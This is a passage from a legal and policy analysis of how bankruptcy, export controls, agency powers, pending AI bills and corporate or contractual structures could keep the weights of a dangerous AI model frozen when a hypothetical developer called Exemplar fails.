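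The government's review takes time, which hurts a foreign bidder even if the government approves the sale. It can include a 45-day review, a 45-day investigation and 15 days for the president to decide. If Exemplar's $20 million weights lost $3.3 million in value a month, as in the earlier example, the full 105 days would cost about $11.5 million. The managers could reasonably prefer a lower American bid that would close sooner. Antitrust review of an American buyer is faster because the Bankruptcy Code usually shortens the initial waiting period to 15 days, but it concerns competition, not the model's safety.

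CFIUS's authority also has a gap, because it generally depends on a foreign buyer acquiring or investing in an American business. A foreign company that bought only a non-exclusive license and a copy of the weights, and took on no employees or customers, might argue that it had acquired no business. If that argument succeeded, the government would have to rely on export controls.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

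Export controls restrict what people in the United States may send or disclose to foreigners. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The government then used its export powers against specific models.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for all customers. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had barred the company from distributing them to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off everyone to make sure it complied, and that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter imposing the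 ban.

The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

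Members of Congress from both parties questioned the department's authority. Six days after it issued the order, four representatives sent a letter asking for the order's legal basis and technical evaluations (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, senators asked whether the administration would keep using export controls against foreigners inside the country and how that fit with existing law (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

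A similar letter to a bankrupt Exemplar could stop its service overnight. If Exemplar could not reliably tell which customers were American, it might have to cut off all of them, as Anthropic did. Revenue would stop, foreign engineers could lose access to the model, and bidders would have to keep foreign employees away from the weights. The sale price would probably fall sharply. The automatic stay would not help Exemplar, because the government would be using its regulatory power.

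But the order would still let Exemplar keep the weights, run them with American staff and sell them to an American company. That buyer could train the model further or remove its safeguards. If the restriction came from a letter to Exemplar alone, the department would probably have to notify the buyer separately. An American owner could also try to publish the weights for anyone to download, since export rules generally exempt published technology, though the department would presumably try to stop it.

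Similarly, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions during a declared emergency, but only when a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. All these rules reduce the number of possible buyers, which lowers what creditors lose if the model is frozen, but none requires a freeze when a well-funded American bidder remains.

### Limits on what a regulator may do

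Bankruptcy law restricts regulators too. NextWave, a wireless company, won 63 radio spectrum licenses in 1996 with bids of about $4.7 billion, to be paid in installments. It filed for Chapter 11 in 1998. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then canceled the licenses because NextWave had missed a payment, and auctioned the spectrum again for almost $16 billion.

In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the FCC had illegally cancelled NextWave's licenses. Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government agency from revoking a license solely because a bankrupt company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy could discharge. The FCC said it had a regulatory reason for requiring payment, but the Court held that its motive made no difference.

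The decision still lets an agency revoke a license for safety reasons. If the United States began licensing AI models and Exemplar stopped paying its regulatory fees, an agency that shut down Exemplar's model for nonpayment would probably lose in court. If the agency had also found that the model was dangerous, it would need to make that the actual reason for the shutdown and put the evidence in its record.

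*LaRose v. FCC* (1974) places a milder limit on agencies. LaRose was the receiver for an insolvent broadcaster whose license the FCC had refused to renew because of the company's conduct. He wanted to sell the radio station to repay innocent creditors. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the case back to the FCC, holding that an agency should consider the federal policy of protecting creditors and try to reduce conflicts between that policy and its own.

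The FCC could already allow a sale to a qualified buyer if the people responsible for the misconduct received little or nothing from it. That compromise made sense for a radio station because a new owner could solve the problem. It would also suit a developer that had been careless with a reasonably safe model. If the danger came from the model itself, a new owner might not remove it. The agency could then block the sale and explain why repaying creditors did not justify the risk, since *LaRose* requires an agency to consider creditors but does not give them a veto.

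### What governments could order in December 2026

The Federal Trade Commission Act has the strongest record of any current law for producing deletion orders. State attorneys general enforce similar laws against unfair and deceptive practices and could ask a state court for the same remedy. They might also argue that a dangerous model is a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the community's health or safety. No established line of cases applies public nuisance law to model weights, and a judge would want evidence of a specific threat.

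The newer state laws on advanced AI do not fill the gap. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, which could give a state official grounds to object if a bankrupt company dismissed its security team. But that duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Exemplar's revenue is $6 million a month, or $72 million a year.

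Federal policy has relied heavily on voluntary cooperation. According to ML Strategies, a June 2026 executive order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval of AI models. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House announced another order and an industry accord in September, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

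Officials have nevertheless influenced when companies release their models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it more widely after the administration approved in July. A healthy company has reasons to accept such a request, including future government contracts and fear of stricter rules, but neither applies to a trustee who is about to close Exemplar. If an official asked the trustee to hold back the weights but cited no law, creditors could object that the trustee was giving away their money as a favor.

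### What the pending bills would add

Congress is considering three major bills on advanced AI, and none had become law by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main power over a dangerous model | Difficulty in a bankruptcy |
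|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders, but no binding federal safety standards | Orders in the July text expire unless officials renew them |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | A private sale of weights may not count as a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, power to block release and emergency halting orders | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors describe "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, that authority would start almost immediately. The draft would also let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow, which could restrict a buyer who planned to train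 Exemplar's model further.

Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act's approval requirement could lower the price of an unreleased model, because a bidder would not know whether it could offer the model to the public. The bidder might still buy the weights for its own research unless the law also covered that.

A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to shut them down. That ability would help while Exemplar was running the model on its own computers, but Exemplar might not be able to shut down a copy on a buyer's computers.

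An emergency order could survive a bankruptcy sale under the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, which has since been revised. In that version, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

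The order would bind the developer's "successors and assigns", so a buyer could not escape it by purchasing Exemplar's assets free and clear. It would ordinarily cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to 10 years in prison. Only a federal court in Washington, D.C., could suspend or limit the order, so the bankruptcy judge could not set it aside to help a sale.

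Sealing a model permanently would still be difficult. The secretary would normally start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then could issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal would last no more than 90 days and require a new finding of imminent danger. To keep Exemplar's model sealed for a decade, officials would have to make that finding about 40 times, perhaps under several presidents. Between renewals, the weights would remain an asset that might become valuable again, so creditors could reasonably ask the trustee to wait.

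The text also leaves unclear whether the secretary could act on a model that nobody is using. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes storing a model, but the secretary's power covers only development, deployment and internal use. Weights that a trustee is only storing might fall outside that power until a buyer started running them. A proposed sale might count as deployment, but the section on emergency orders mentions neither sales nor deletion.

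Another clause could make a freeze harder to obtain. It would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal agency or official, including the president, to restrict a developer's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary of commerce chose not to act, no other federal agency could restrict Exemplar's use of the model on that ground. The Federal Trade Commission could presumably still act against deception or unlawfully obtained data.

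## Making a freeze binding before or during bankruptcy

No US statute expressly lets an agency freeze a model because of its capabilities, so a developer that wants its weights frozen if the company fails has to arrange this while it can still pay its bills. Most safety promises AI companies make would not bind a trustee. Transferring ownership of the weights to someone else works better, if the company does it early enough or gets a fair price. Congress could also add a freeze to the Bankruptcy Code, which already protects the public in a few industries.

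### A public benefit charter

A public benefit corporation has the most freedom before it files for bankruptcy. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 Delaware Court of Chancery decision about one such company, MPower Financing. MPower was running out of cash and about to break the terms of its loans when its independent directors accepted financing that raised two lenders' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had to get the best price, as Delaware law ordinarily requires when control of a company changes hands.

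The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance profit against the company's mission. A Delaware statute protects their decision if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

If Exemplar's charter named AI safety, its directors could rely on this ruling to sell the company to a lower bidder who promised to seal the model. The ruling is weaker support for deleting the weights and getting nothing in return, because the MPower deal brought in money and the shareholders never challenged how the directors balanced competing interests.

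After Exemplar files, a judge may appoint a trustee, who takes control of the weights from the whole board, including any directors the charter had put in charge of safety. If the managers stay in control, they could cite Hampson's argument that section 959(b), which requires trustees to follow state law, also requires managers to keep balancing profit against the company's mission. Hampson concedes that the argument has weaknesses. Several courts have held that section 959(a), on lawsuits against trustees, does not cover breaches of fiduciary duty, which suggests that the statute is about a trustee's obligations to outsiders. Courts also disagree about whether section 959(b) applies in Chapter 7. In a post for the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022), Hampson acknowledged that the duty to maximize value might "replace or wash out" the directors' duties.

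Courts have approved lower bids, but usually for financial reasons. Hampson cites *Bakalis* (1998), in which a Chapter 7 trustee sold shares in a neighborhood bank in Queens for $10.5 million instead of $11.2 million. The higher bidder, a competing bank, had reserved broad rights to back out of the deal. In *160 Royal Palm* (2019), a court approved a bid $1 million lower because the higher bidder had defaulted in a similar auction. The law is much less settled on whether a bid that pays creditors less but saves more jobs can be the better one. Silberglied (2021) found only one reported opinion that addressed the question, in a passing remark 27 years earlier.

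Managers who want the company's mission to count should therefore say so before the auction. In a 2020 Wyoming case, a bidder complained that the seller had given it no credit for planning to keep a plant open, but the bidder had not raised the point during the bidding. Exemplar could ask the judge to approve bidding procedures that give bidders a set amount of credit for promising to seal the weights. Hampson also suggests a "benefit committee" to represent the company's mission, alongside the creditors' committee.

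Creditors could reply that Exemplar's commitment to safety was mostly marketing and that they should not have to pay for it now. Hampson takes that objection seriously and accepts that requiring the highest bid would usefully discipline a failing business.

### Safety policies and Anthropic's preservation pledge

A safety policy is usually a statement of how a company intends to behave. Unless the company has put the policy in a contract, outsiders normally cannot enforce it, and a trustee can change it. A regulator might call the broken promise deceptive, as the Federal Trade Commission did when Toysmart offered its customer list for sale. But Toysmart had made its promise to the customers on the list, while most of the people a safety policy protects have never dealt with the company.

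Some policies would not call for a freeze even if a trustee followed them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026.

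The pledge conflicts with deleting the weights, but it does not require Anthropic to keep them sealed. One of its stated aims is to keep open the option of making old models available again. In a bankruptcy, a trustee could sell copies of the retired models and keep the originals without breaking the pledge. The pledge also does not cover the weights after the company ceases to exist. Creditors might accept sealing retired models, which would probably sell for little, but they would resist sealing the company's best model.

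### A contract not to transfer the weights

Suppose Exemplar signed a contract in which it promised a safety institute never to transfer its model's weights, and the institute agreed to test the model each year. Because both sides still have obligations, a trustee could reject the contract under section 365.

The Supreme Court explained the effect of rejection in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019). Tempnology, a sportswear maker, had licensed its Coolcore trademark to Mission. In bankruptcy it rejected the license and argued that Mission could no longer use the trademark. The Court disagreed. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan held that rejection breaches a contract but does not rescind it. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019) explains that the other party keeps the rights it had before the breach, and Foley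 & Lardner (2019) note that the ruling covers every contract a company can reject under section 365.

The institute could argue that its surviving rights include the right to stop a transfer. Outside bankruptcy, a judge can sometimes order a company to keep a promise not to transfer something when money would be a poor substitute. The trustee would reply that Mission wanted to keep using something it already had, while the institute wants Exemplar to keep performing the contract, and that rejection is meant to release a company from having to perform.

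The Bankruptcy Code's definition of a claim might settle the dispute. A right to a court order is a claim only if the same breach also gives rise to a right to payment. If the institute could accept money instead, it would probably become one more unsecured creditor. A large penalty for breaking the promise could therefore backfire, because it would set a sum that the institute could accept in place of the promise.

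The table shows how little the penalty might deter a trustee. It uses the earlier example, in which Exemplar sells for $100 million with the weights and $80 million without them, and assumes a valid penalty of $50 million.

| | Exemplar keeps its promise | Exemplar breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $80 million | $100 million |
| Left for unsecured creditors | nothing | $20 million |
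| Total unsecured claims | $200 million | $250 million |
| Institute receives | nothing | $4 million |
| Other unsecured creditors receive | nothing | $16 million |

A solvent company that broke the promise would pay a $50 million penalty to gain $20 million. In bankruptcy, the estate pays eight cents on the dollar, so the penalty falls to $4 million and the other creditors gain $16 million.

Exemplar might instead agree that the weights will pass to the institute if Exemplar files for bankruptcy. But section 363(l) generally lets a trustee sell property despite a clause that takes it away because the company is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. A clause with a different trigger, such as a failed safety test, would have a better chance of being enforced. Even then, the institute might need the judge to lift the automatic stay before it could collect the weights.

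### Whether a sale removes a restriction on use

A contract normally binds only the parties to it, so a buyer could ignore Exemplar's promise unless the institute had a right in the weights themselves. The buyer would want the sale order to remove any such right. Section 363(f), reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, lets a trustee sell property free and clear of someone else's interest if at least one of these conditions holds:

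- Other law permits the sale free of the interest.
- The holder consents.
- The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the total value of all liens on the property.
- There is a genuine dispute about the interest.
- A court could make the holder accept money instead.

The Code does not define an "interest" in property, as Roberts (2007) points out in *Exploring the Outer Limits of § 363(f) Clearance*. Courts have reached different results about rights to use or control land. DailyDAC describes a case in which a golf course was sold to a buyer who wanted to develop it, but the Eighth Circuit let nearby homeowners enforce an implied restriction that kept the land a golf course, despite a sweeping sale order. In another case, a city kept its right to approve the operator of a car dealership, even though the sale order expressly removed that right.

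*Precision Indus v Qualitech Steel* reached the opposite result. A company leased a warehouse from a bankrupt steelmaker. The bankruptcy court ruled that the buyer of the steelmaker's property took it free of the tenant's right to occupy the warehouse, and the Seventh Circuit agreed in 2003.

The institute would compare itself to the homeowners, who wanted the land used in a particular way. It is hard to say what payment would make up for losing that. But restrictions on land have a long legal history and usually appear in public records, so buyers can find them. Courts are much less willing to enforce restrictions that follow movable property to new owners, and weights are files that anyone can copy.

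Showing that the promise is not an "interest" might not help the institute either, because the sale order would leave the promise in place but it would still bind only Exemplar. If the promise is an interest, the trustee can try to remove it, but section 363(e) requires the judge to protect the holder if the holder asks, including by attaching conditions to the sale or prohibiting it. The institute would have to prove that its interest was valid, and the trustee would have to prove that the protection was adequate. A judge might decide that a share of the sale price was adequate protection.

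A limit on what Exemplar owned in the first place is more durable, because the estate gets only the rights the company had. Campbell (2026) applies this rule to business data in *“Free and Clear” Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation*. Campbell also doubts that a sale removes regulatory duties, and recommends that a buyer's plans to train AI on the data be evaluated before the court approves the sale.

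### Why a nonprofit parent is not enough

Nonprofits have protections that Exemplar would lack. Under section 363(d)(1), a corporation that is not a moneyed or commercial business can sell property only as the law outside bankruptcy allows. Section 541(f) applies a similar rule when a tax-exempt charity transfers property to a recipient that is not a tax-exempt charity. State law often gives the attorney general a say in such transfers and requires the proceeds to serve the charity's purpose.

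Nonprofit Quarterly's *Navigating a Nonprofit Corporation through Bankruptcy* explains that a nonprofit board owes its duties to the organization's stated purpose and need not maximize the enterprise's value. The Bankruptcy Code also prevents creditors from forcing a nonprofit into bankruptcy or moving its Chapter 11 case to Chapter 7 without its consent. Managers of a nonprofit developer would therefore not face a forced move to Chapter 7, which is the most serious threat to a freeze at Exemplar.

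These rules do not guarantee a freeze. A nonprofit's creditors still expect payment, and a lender could ask to foreclose. An attorney general might also prefer to sell the weights and spend the money on safety research.

Exemplar's weights would not get the same protection if a charity owned all of Exemplar's shares, because Exemplar would still be a separate commercial company that owned the weights and owed the debts. When Exemplar filed for bankruptcy, the weights would enter its estate. The charity, as a shareholder, would be last in line for payment and could not use its mission to veto a trustee's sale. If the charity itself went bankrupt, the nonprofit rules would govern the sale of its shares in Exemplar, but Exemplar could still sell the weights.

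### Putting the weights in separate hands

The charity would be in a much stronger position if it owned the weights directly and licensed them to Exemplar. Exemplar's estate would then include the license but not the weights, and the license could forbid transfers. The charity would need to keep its own accounts, board and bank balance, because judges occasionally merge the estates of companies that have operated as one.

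The timing of a transfer matters most. Under section 548, a trustee can undo a transfer made in the two years before filing if the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value. State laws often cover a longer period. Suppose Exemplar sold weights worth $20 million to the charity for $1 million six months before filing, when it was already insolvent. The trustee could seek the weights or their value, even if everyone involved cared only about safety. The Code protects some charitable gifts from this rule, but only cash and financial instruments given by individuals.

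The charity would be safer if it had owned the project from the start, before there were weights to transfer or creditors to harm. The contracts would also have to make it the owner of every later version. Otherwise, the charity might own an obsolete model while Exemplar's estate owned the current one.

Lawsuits over these transfers can take years. Wu (2026), in *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk*, describes them as contests between paid experts over a company's past value, which judges find hard to assess without being influenced by hindsight. Model weights would be at least as hard to value. A long dispute might keep Exemplar's weights off the market until they were nearly worthless, but the charity could still owe their value on the day it received them.

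The Code defines a transfer broadly enough to include disposing of property, but if a company deletes the weights just before filing, there is no recipient from whom a trustee could recover anything. The trustee would more likely sue the directors.

#### A lien held by a safety body

A safety body could also lend Exemplar money and take a lien on the weights. It would then have a right to protection in the bankruptcy and, if the weights were sold, could normally bid the debt it was owed instead of cash. But a lien only secures repayment of the debt. If the body had lent $5 million and somebody offered $20 million for the weights, the judge could approve the sale and have the body repaid from the proceeds, and the buyer would get the weights.

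The body would need to lend more than rivals would pay to have much control. If it had lent $30 million, it could bid that debt against a $20 million cash offer, take the weights and seal them. It would not get the $30 million back, and Exemplar might already have spent the money on training a more capable model.

The lien could also fail. Section 547 lets a trustee cancel many liens that a company grants for old debts in the 90 days before filing. If Exemplar was insolvent and received nothing for the lien, the lien could be a fraudulent transfer. The judge could let a new lender take priority over the body if the body had adequate protection, or could restrict, for cause, the body's right to bid its debt. Courts disagree about whether a sale free of liens must bring in more than the full debt or only more than the liens are worth. On the second view, the body could not block a sale just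 by being owed a very large debt.

#### Purchase by a government or charity

Buying the weights while Exemplar is solvent avoids most of these problems. A fair price replaces the value of the weights, so creditors have little reason to object, and Exemplar only has to promise to hand over or delete its copies. In a bankruptcy, the same buyer would have to beat rival bidders.

The risk then shifts to the new owner. A government might buy dangerous weights to keep them away from criminals, then use them for intelligence work. A later administration could sell them. A charity could run out of money for security or change its leadership, although the nonprofit rules would still limit what its trustee could do. The sale contract could require the charity to delete the weights before its security budget ran out, and give an outside body the right to sue if it did not.

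### What Congress could borrow from other industries

Contracts protect the public only if a company chooses to sign them. Congress could impose a similar restriction on every developer, and it already treats some failing businesses differently because outsiders depend on them.

The smallest change would be modeled on section 333, which covers patient care ombudsmen. When a health care business files for bankruptcy, the court must order an ombudsman's appointment within 30 days unless it finds that patients do not need one. The ombudsman monitors the quality of care, reports at least every 60 days and alerts the court if care is getting significantly worse.

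An AI version would need people who could test the model securely and explain the results to a judge without publishing dangerous details. Like the privacy ombudsman in the 23andMe case, they could advise on a sale but not block it. The estate would pay for their work, so a $1 million evaluation would reduce the amount left for Exemplar's unsecured creditors from $20 million to $19 million, apart from any effect on the bidding. A cost that small probably wouldn't lead lenders to charge much more.

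#### The public interest in railroad cases

The U.S. Code's *Protection of the public interest* (2023) goes further for railroad reorganizations. When the court and the trustee apply certain sections, they "shall consider the public interest" as well as the interests of the company, creditors and shareholders. A railroad reorganization also always has a trustee. Under section 1163 of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title, the secretary of transportation lists five qualified, disinterested people, and the U.S. Trustee appoints one of them.

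The principle predates the present Bankruptcy Code. In a 1943 railroad case, the U.S. Supreme Court balanced the public's interest in an adequate, properly financed transportation system against creditors' claims.

An AI version of the railroad bankruptcy rules could require a technically qualified trustee and make public safety a legitimate reason to reject a buyer. Copying section 1165 would not be enough, because its duty to consider the public interest applies only to listed sections, and section 363, which governs asset sales, is not one of them. Congress would have to extend the duty to asset sales and say that the public interest can include stopping the work, since in railroad cases the public usually wants trains to keep running.

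If a judge turned down a higher bid, creditors would bear the loss and might demand compensation. After the Penn Central railroad failed, creditors argued that the government was using up their property by making the trains run at a loss. The Supreme Court upheld the rescue law in 1974, partly because the creditors could sue the United States for any shortfall. Creditors of a company whose model was frozen could make a similar argument, although the government could reply that it was preventing harm and not using their property to provide a service.

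A duty merely to consider the public interest would also make rulings hard for lenders to predict. One judge might seal a model that another would allow to be sold, so lenders could charge more even to developers whose models were safe.

#### Consent and deletion rules for genetic data

In 2025, after 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, Senators John Cornyn, Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act. It would require a bankrupt company to notify customers and get their consent before selling their genetic information, and to delete any it did not sell.

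No customer can consent on behalf of everyone a model might endanger. An AI version would need an independent evaluator to approve or reject the buyer by a deadline, so that the evaluator could not block a sale by delaying. If the evaluator rejected the buyer and no acceptable one came forward, the trustee would have to delete the weights. This requirement would also cover weights that a trustee would otherwise abandon.

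Refusing Exemplar's only buyer could cost creditors the full $20 million, and lenders would expect developers to pay for that risk in advance. The rule would also need to cover sales of whole companies, including subsidiaries like the one 23andMe used to avoid state consent laws.

#### Taking developers out of the Bankruptcy Code

Section 109(b) excludes banks and insurance companies from Chapter 7, and a related provision keeps them out of Chapter 11. When an insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation normally becomes its receiver and can take control of the bank and sell it without an ordinary bankruptcy auction.

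Excluding frontier developers from bankruptcy would remove the duty to maximize the estate's value, because there would be no estate. But Congress would still have to create a receiver, give it staff and secure computers, and tell it when to put safety ahead of money. The bank receiver is only a partial model, because it must generally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The law would also have to define which companies it covered, probably by the capability of their models or the computing used to train them.

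Insured banks pay premiums into a fund that protects depositors. Frontier developers could spread the loss from a freeze in a similar way, by paying into a fund that compensates creditors when the receiver freezes a model. Healthy developers would object to paying for reckless rivals, so the premiums would need to depend on risk. Without such a fund, the loss would fall on creditors, or on taxpayers if the courts required compensation.

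#### Wu's proposals for defense contractors

Wu thinks Congress should act before companies fail. Private equity firms, which buy companies mostly with borrowed money, acquired more than 1,500 US defense contractors between 2000 and 2022. Wu argues that the resulting debts threaten military supplies and that bankruptcy law responds only after the damage is done. The Anti-Assignment Acts, which restrict transfers of government contracts, do not stop the sale of a whole contractor.

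Wu proposes limiting defense contractors' debt to twice their equity, with quarterly reports and government audits. Regulators would also review debt-funded buyouts in advance. In the most heavily indebted buyouts, debt is about nine times equity, so a company with $300 million of financing might owe $270 million. Under Wu's limit, it could owe at most $200 million, and its owners would have to supply at least $100 million.

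A similar debt limit for AI developers would make bankruptcy less likely and leave fewer creditors to object to a freeze. Congress could also require developers to set aside money for sealing or deleting their models. Shareholders would bear more of the loss, but they would also have received any profits if the company had succeeded. A debt limit would not stop a failed developer from selling its weights, so it would have to accompany a rule about the weights.

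Wu would also add a section 365(q) to the Bankruptcy Code for contracts that are central to national defense and have no ready commercial substitute. Judges would consider, among other factors, whether a national security risk justifies giving the government relief from the automatic stay. The government would have to prove that the risk was actual, not hypothetical. An agency that wanted to seal an AI model might struggle to meet that standard before anyone had misused the model.

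Critics of such limits argue that debt-funded buyouts give companies cheap capital they could not get elsewhere. Wu replies that the goal is to prevent dangerous deals while still allowing sound ones. This reply is less convincing for a young AI developer with few assets besides its model, because restricting its borrowing could force it to sell more shares, merge with a larger rival or abandon a useful project.

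### Borrowing costs and compensation

Lenders would charge more interest under any rule that might destroy their collateral. Suppose a lender with a $60 million loan would recover all of it if Exemplar could sell the weights, but only $50 million if it could not. If Exemplar had a 20 percent chance of failing in a given year and every failure led to a freeze, the lender would expect to lose $2 million a year because of the rule and would have to raise its interest rate by about 3.3 percentage points to cover the loss. If only one failure in ten led to a freeze, the increase would be about a third of a percentage point. A narrow rule with a clear test for danger would therefore cost developers much less than a vague one.

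Higher interest rates could also improve safety, because a developer that expects to pay more to borrow against a dangerous model has a reason to build a safer one or to pay for secure storage in advance. But if the law covered only US developers, some borrowers and projects might move abroad.

Congress could reduce the compensation problem by applying the rule only to loans made after it passed. In *United States v. Security Industrial Bank* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to apply a new Code provision to liens that predated it, because doing so might have taken lenders' property without compensation. Future lenders to Exemplar could charge for the risk, but its existing lender had no chance to, so sealing the weights that secured the old loan might require a payment from the government or an industry fund.
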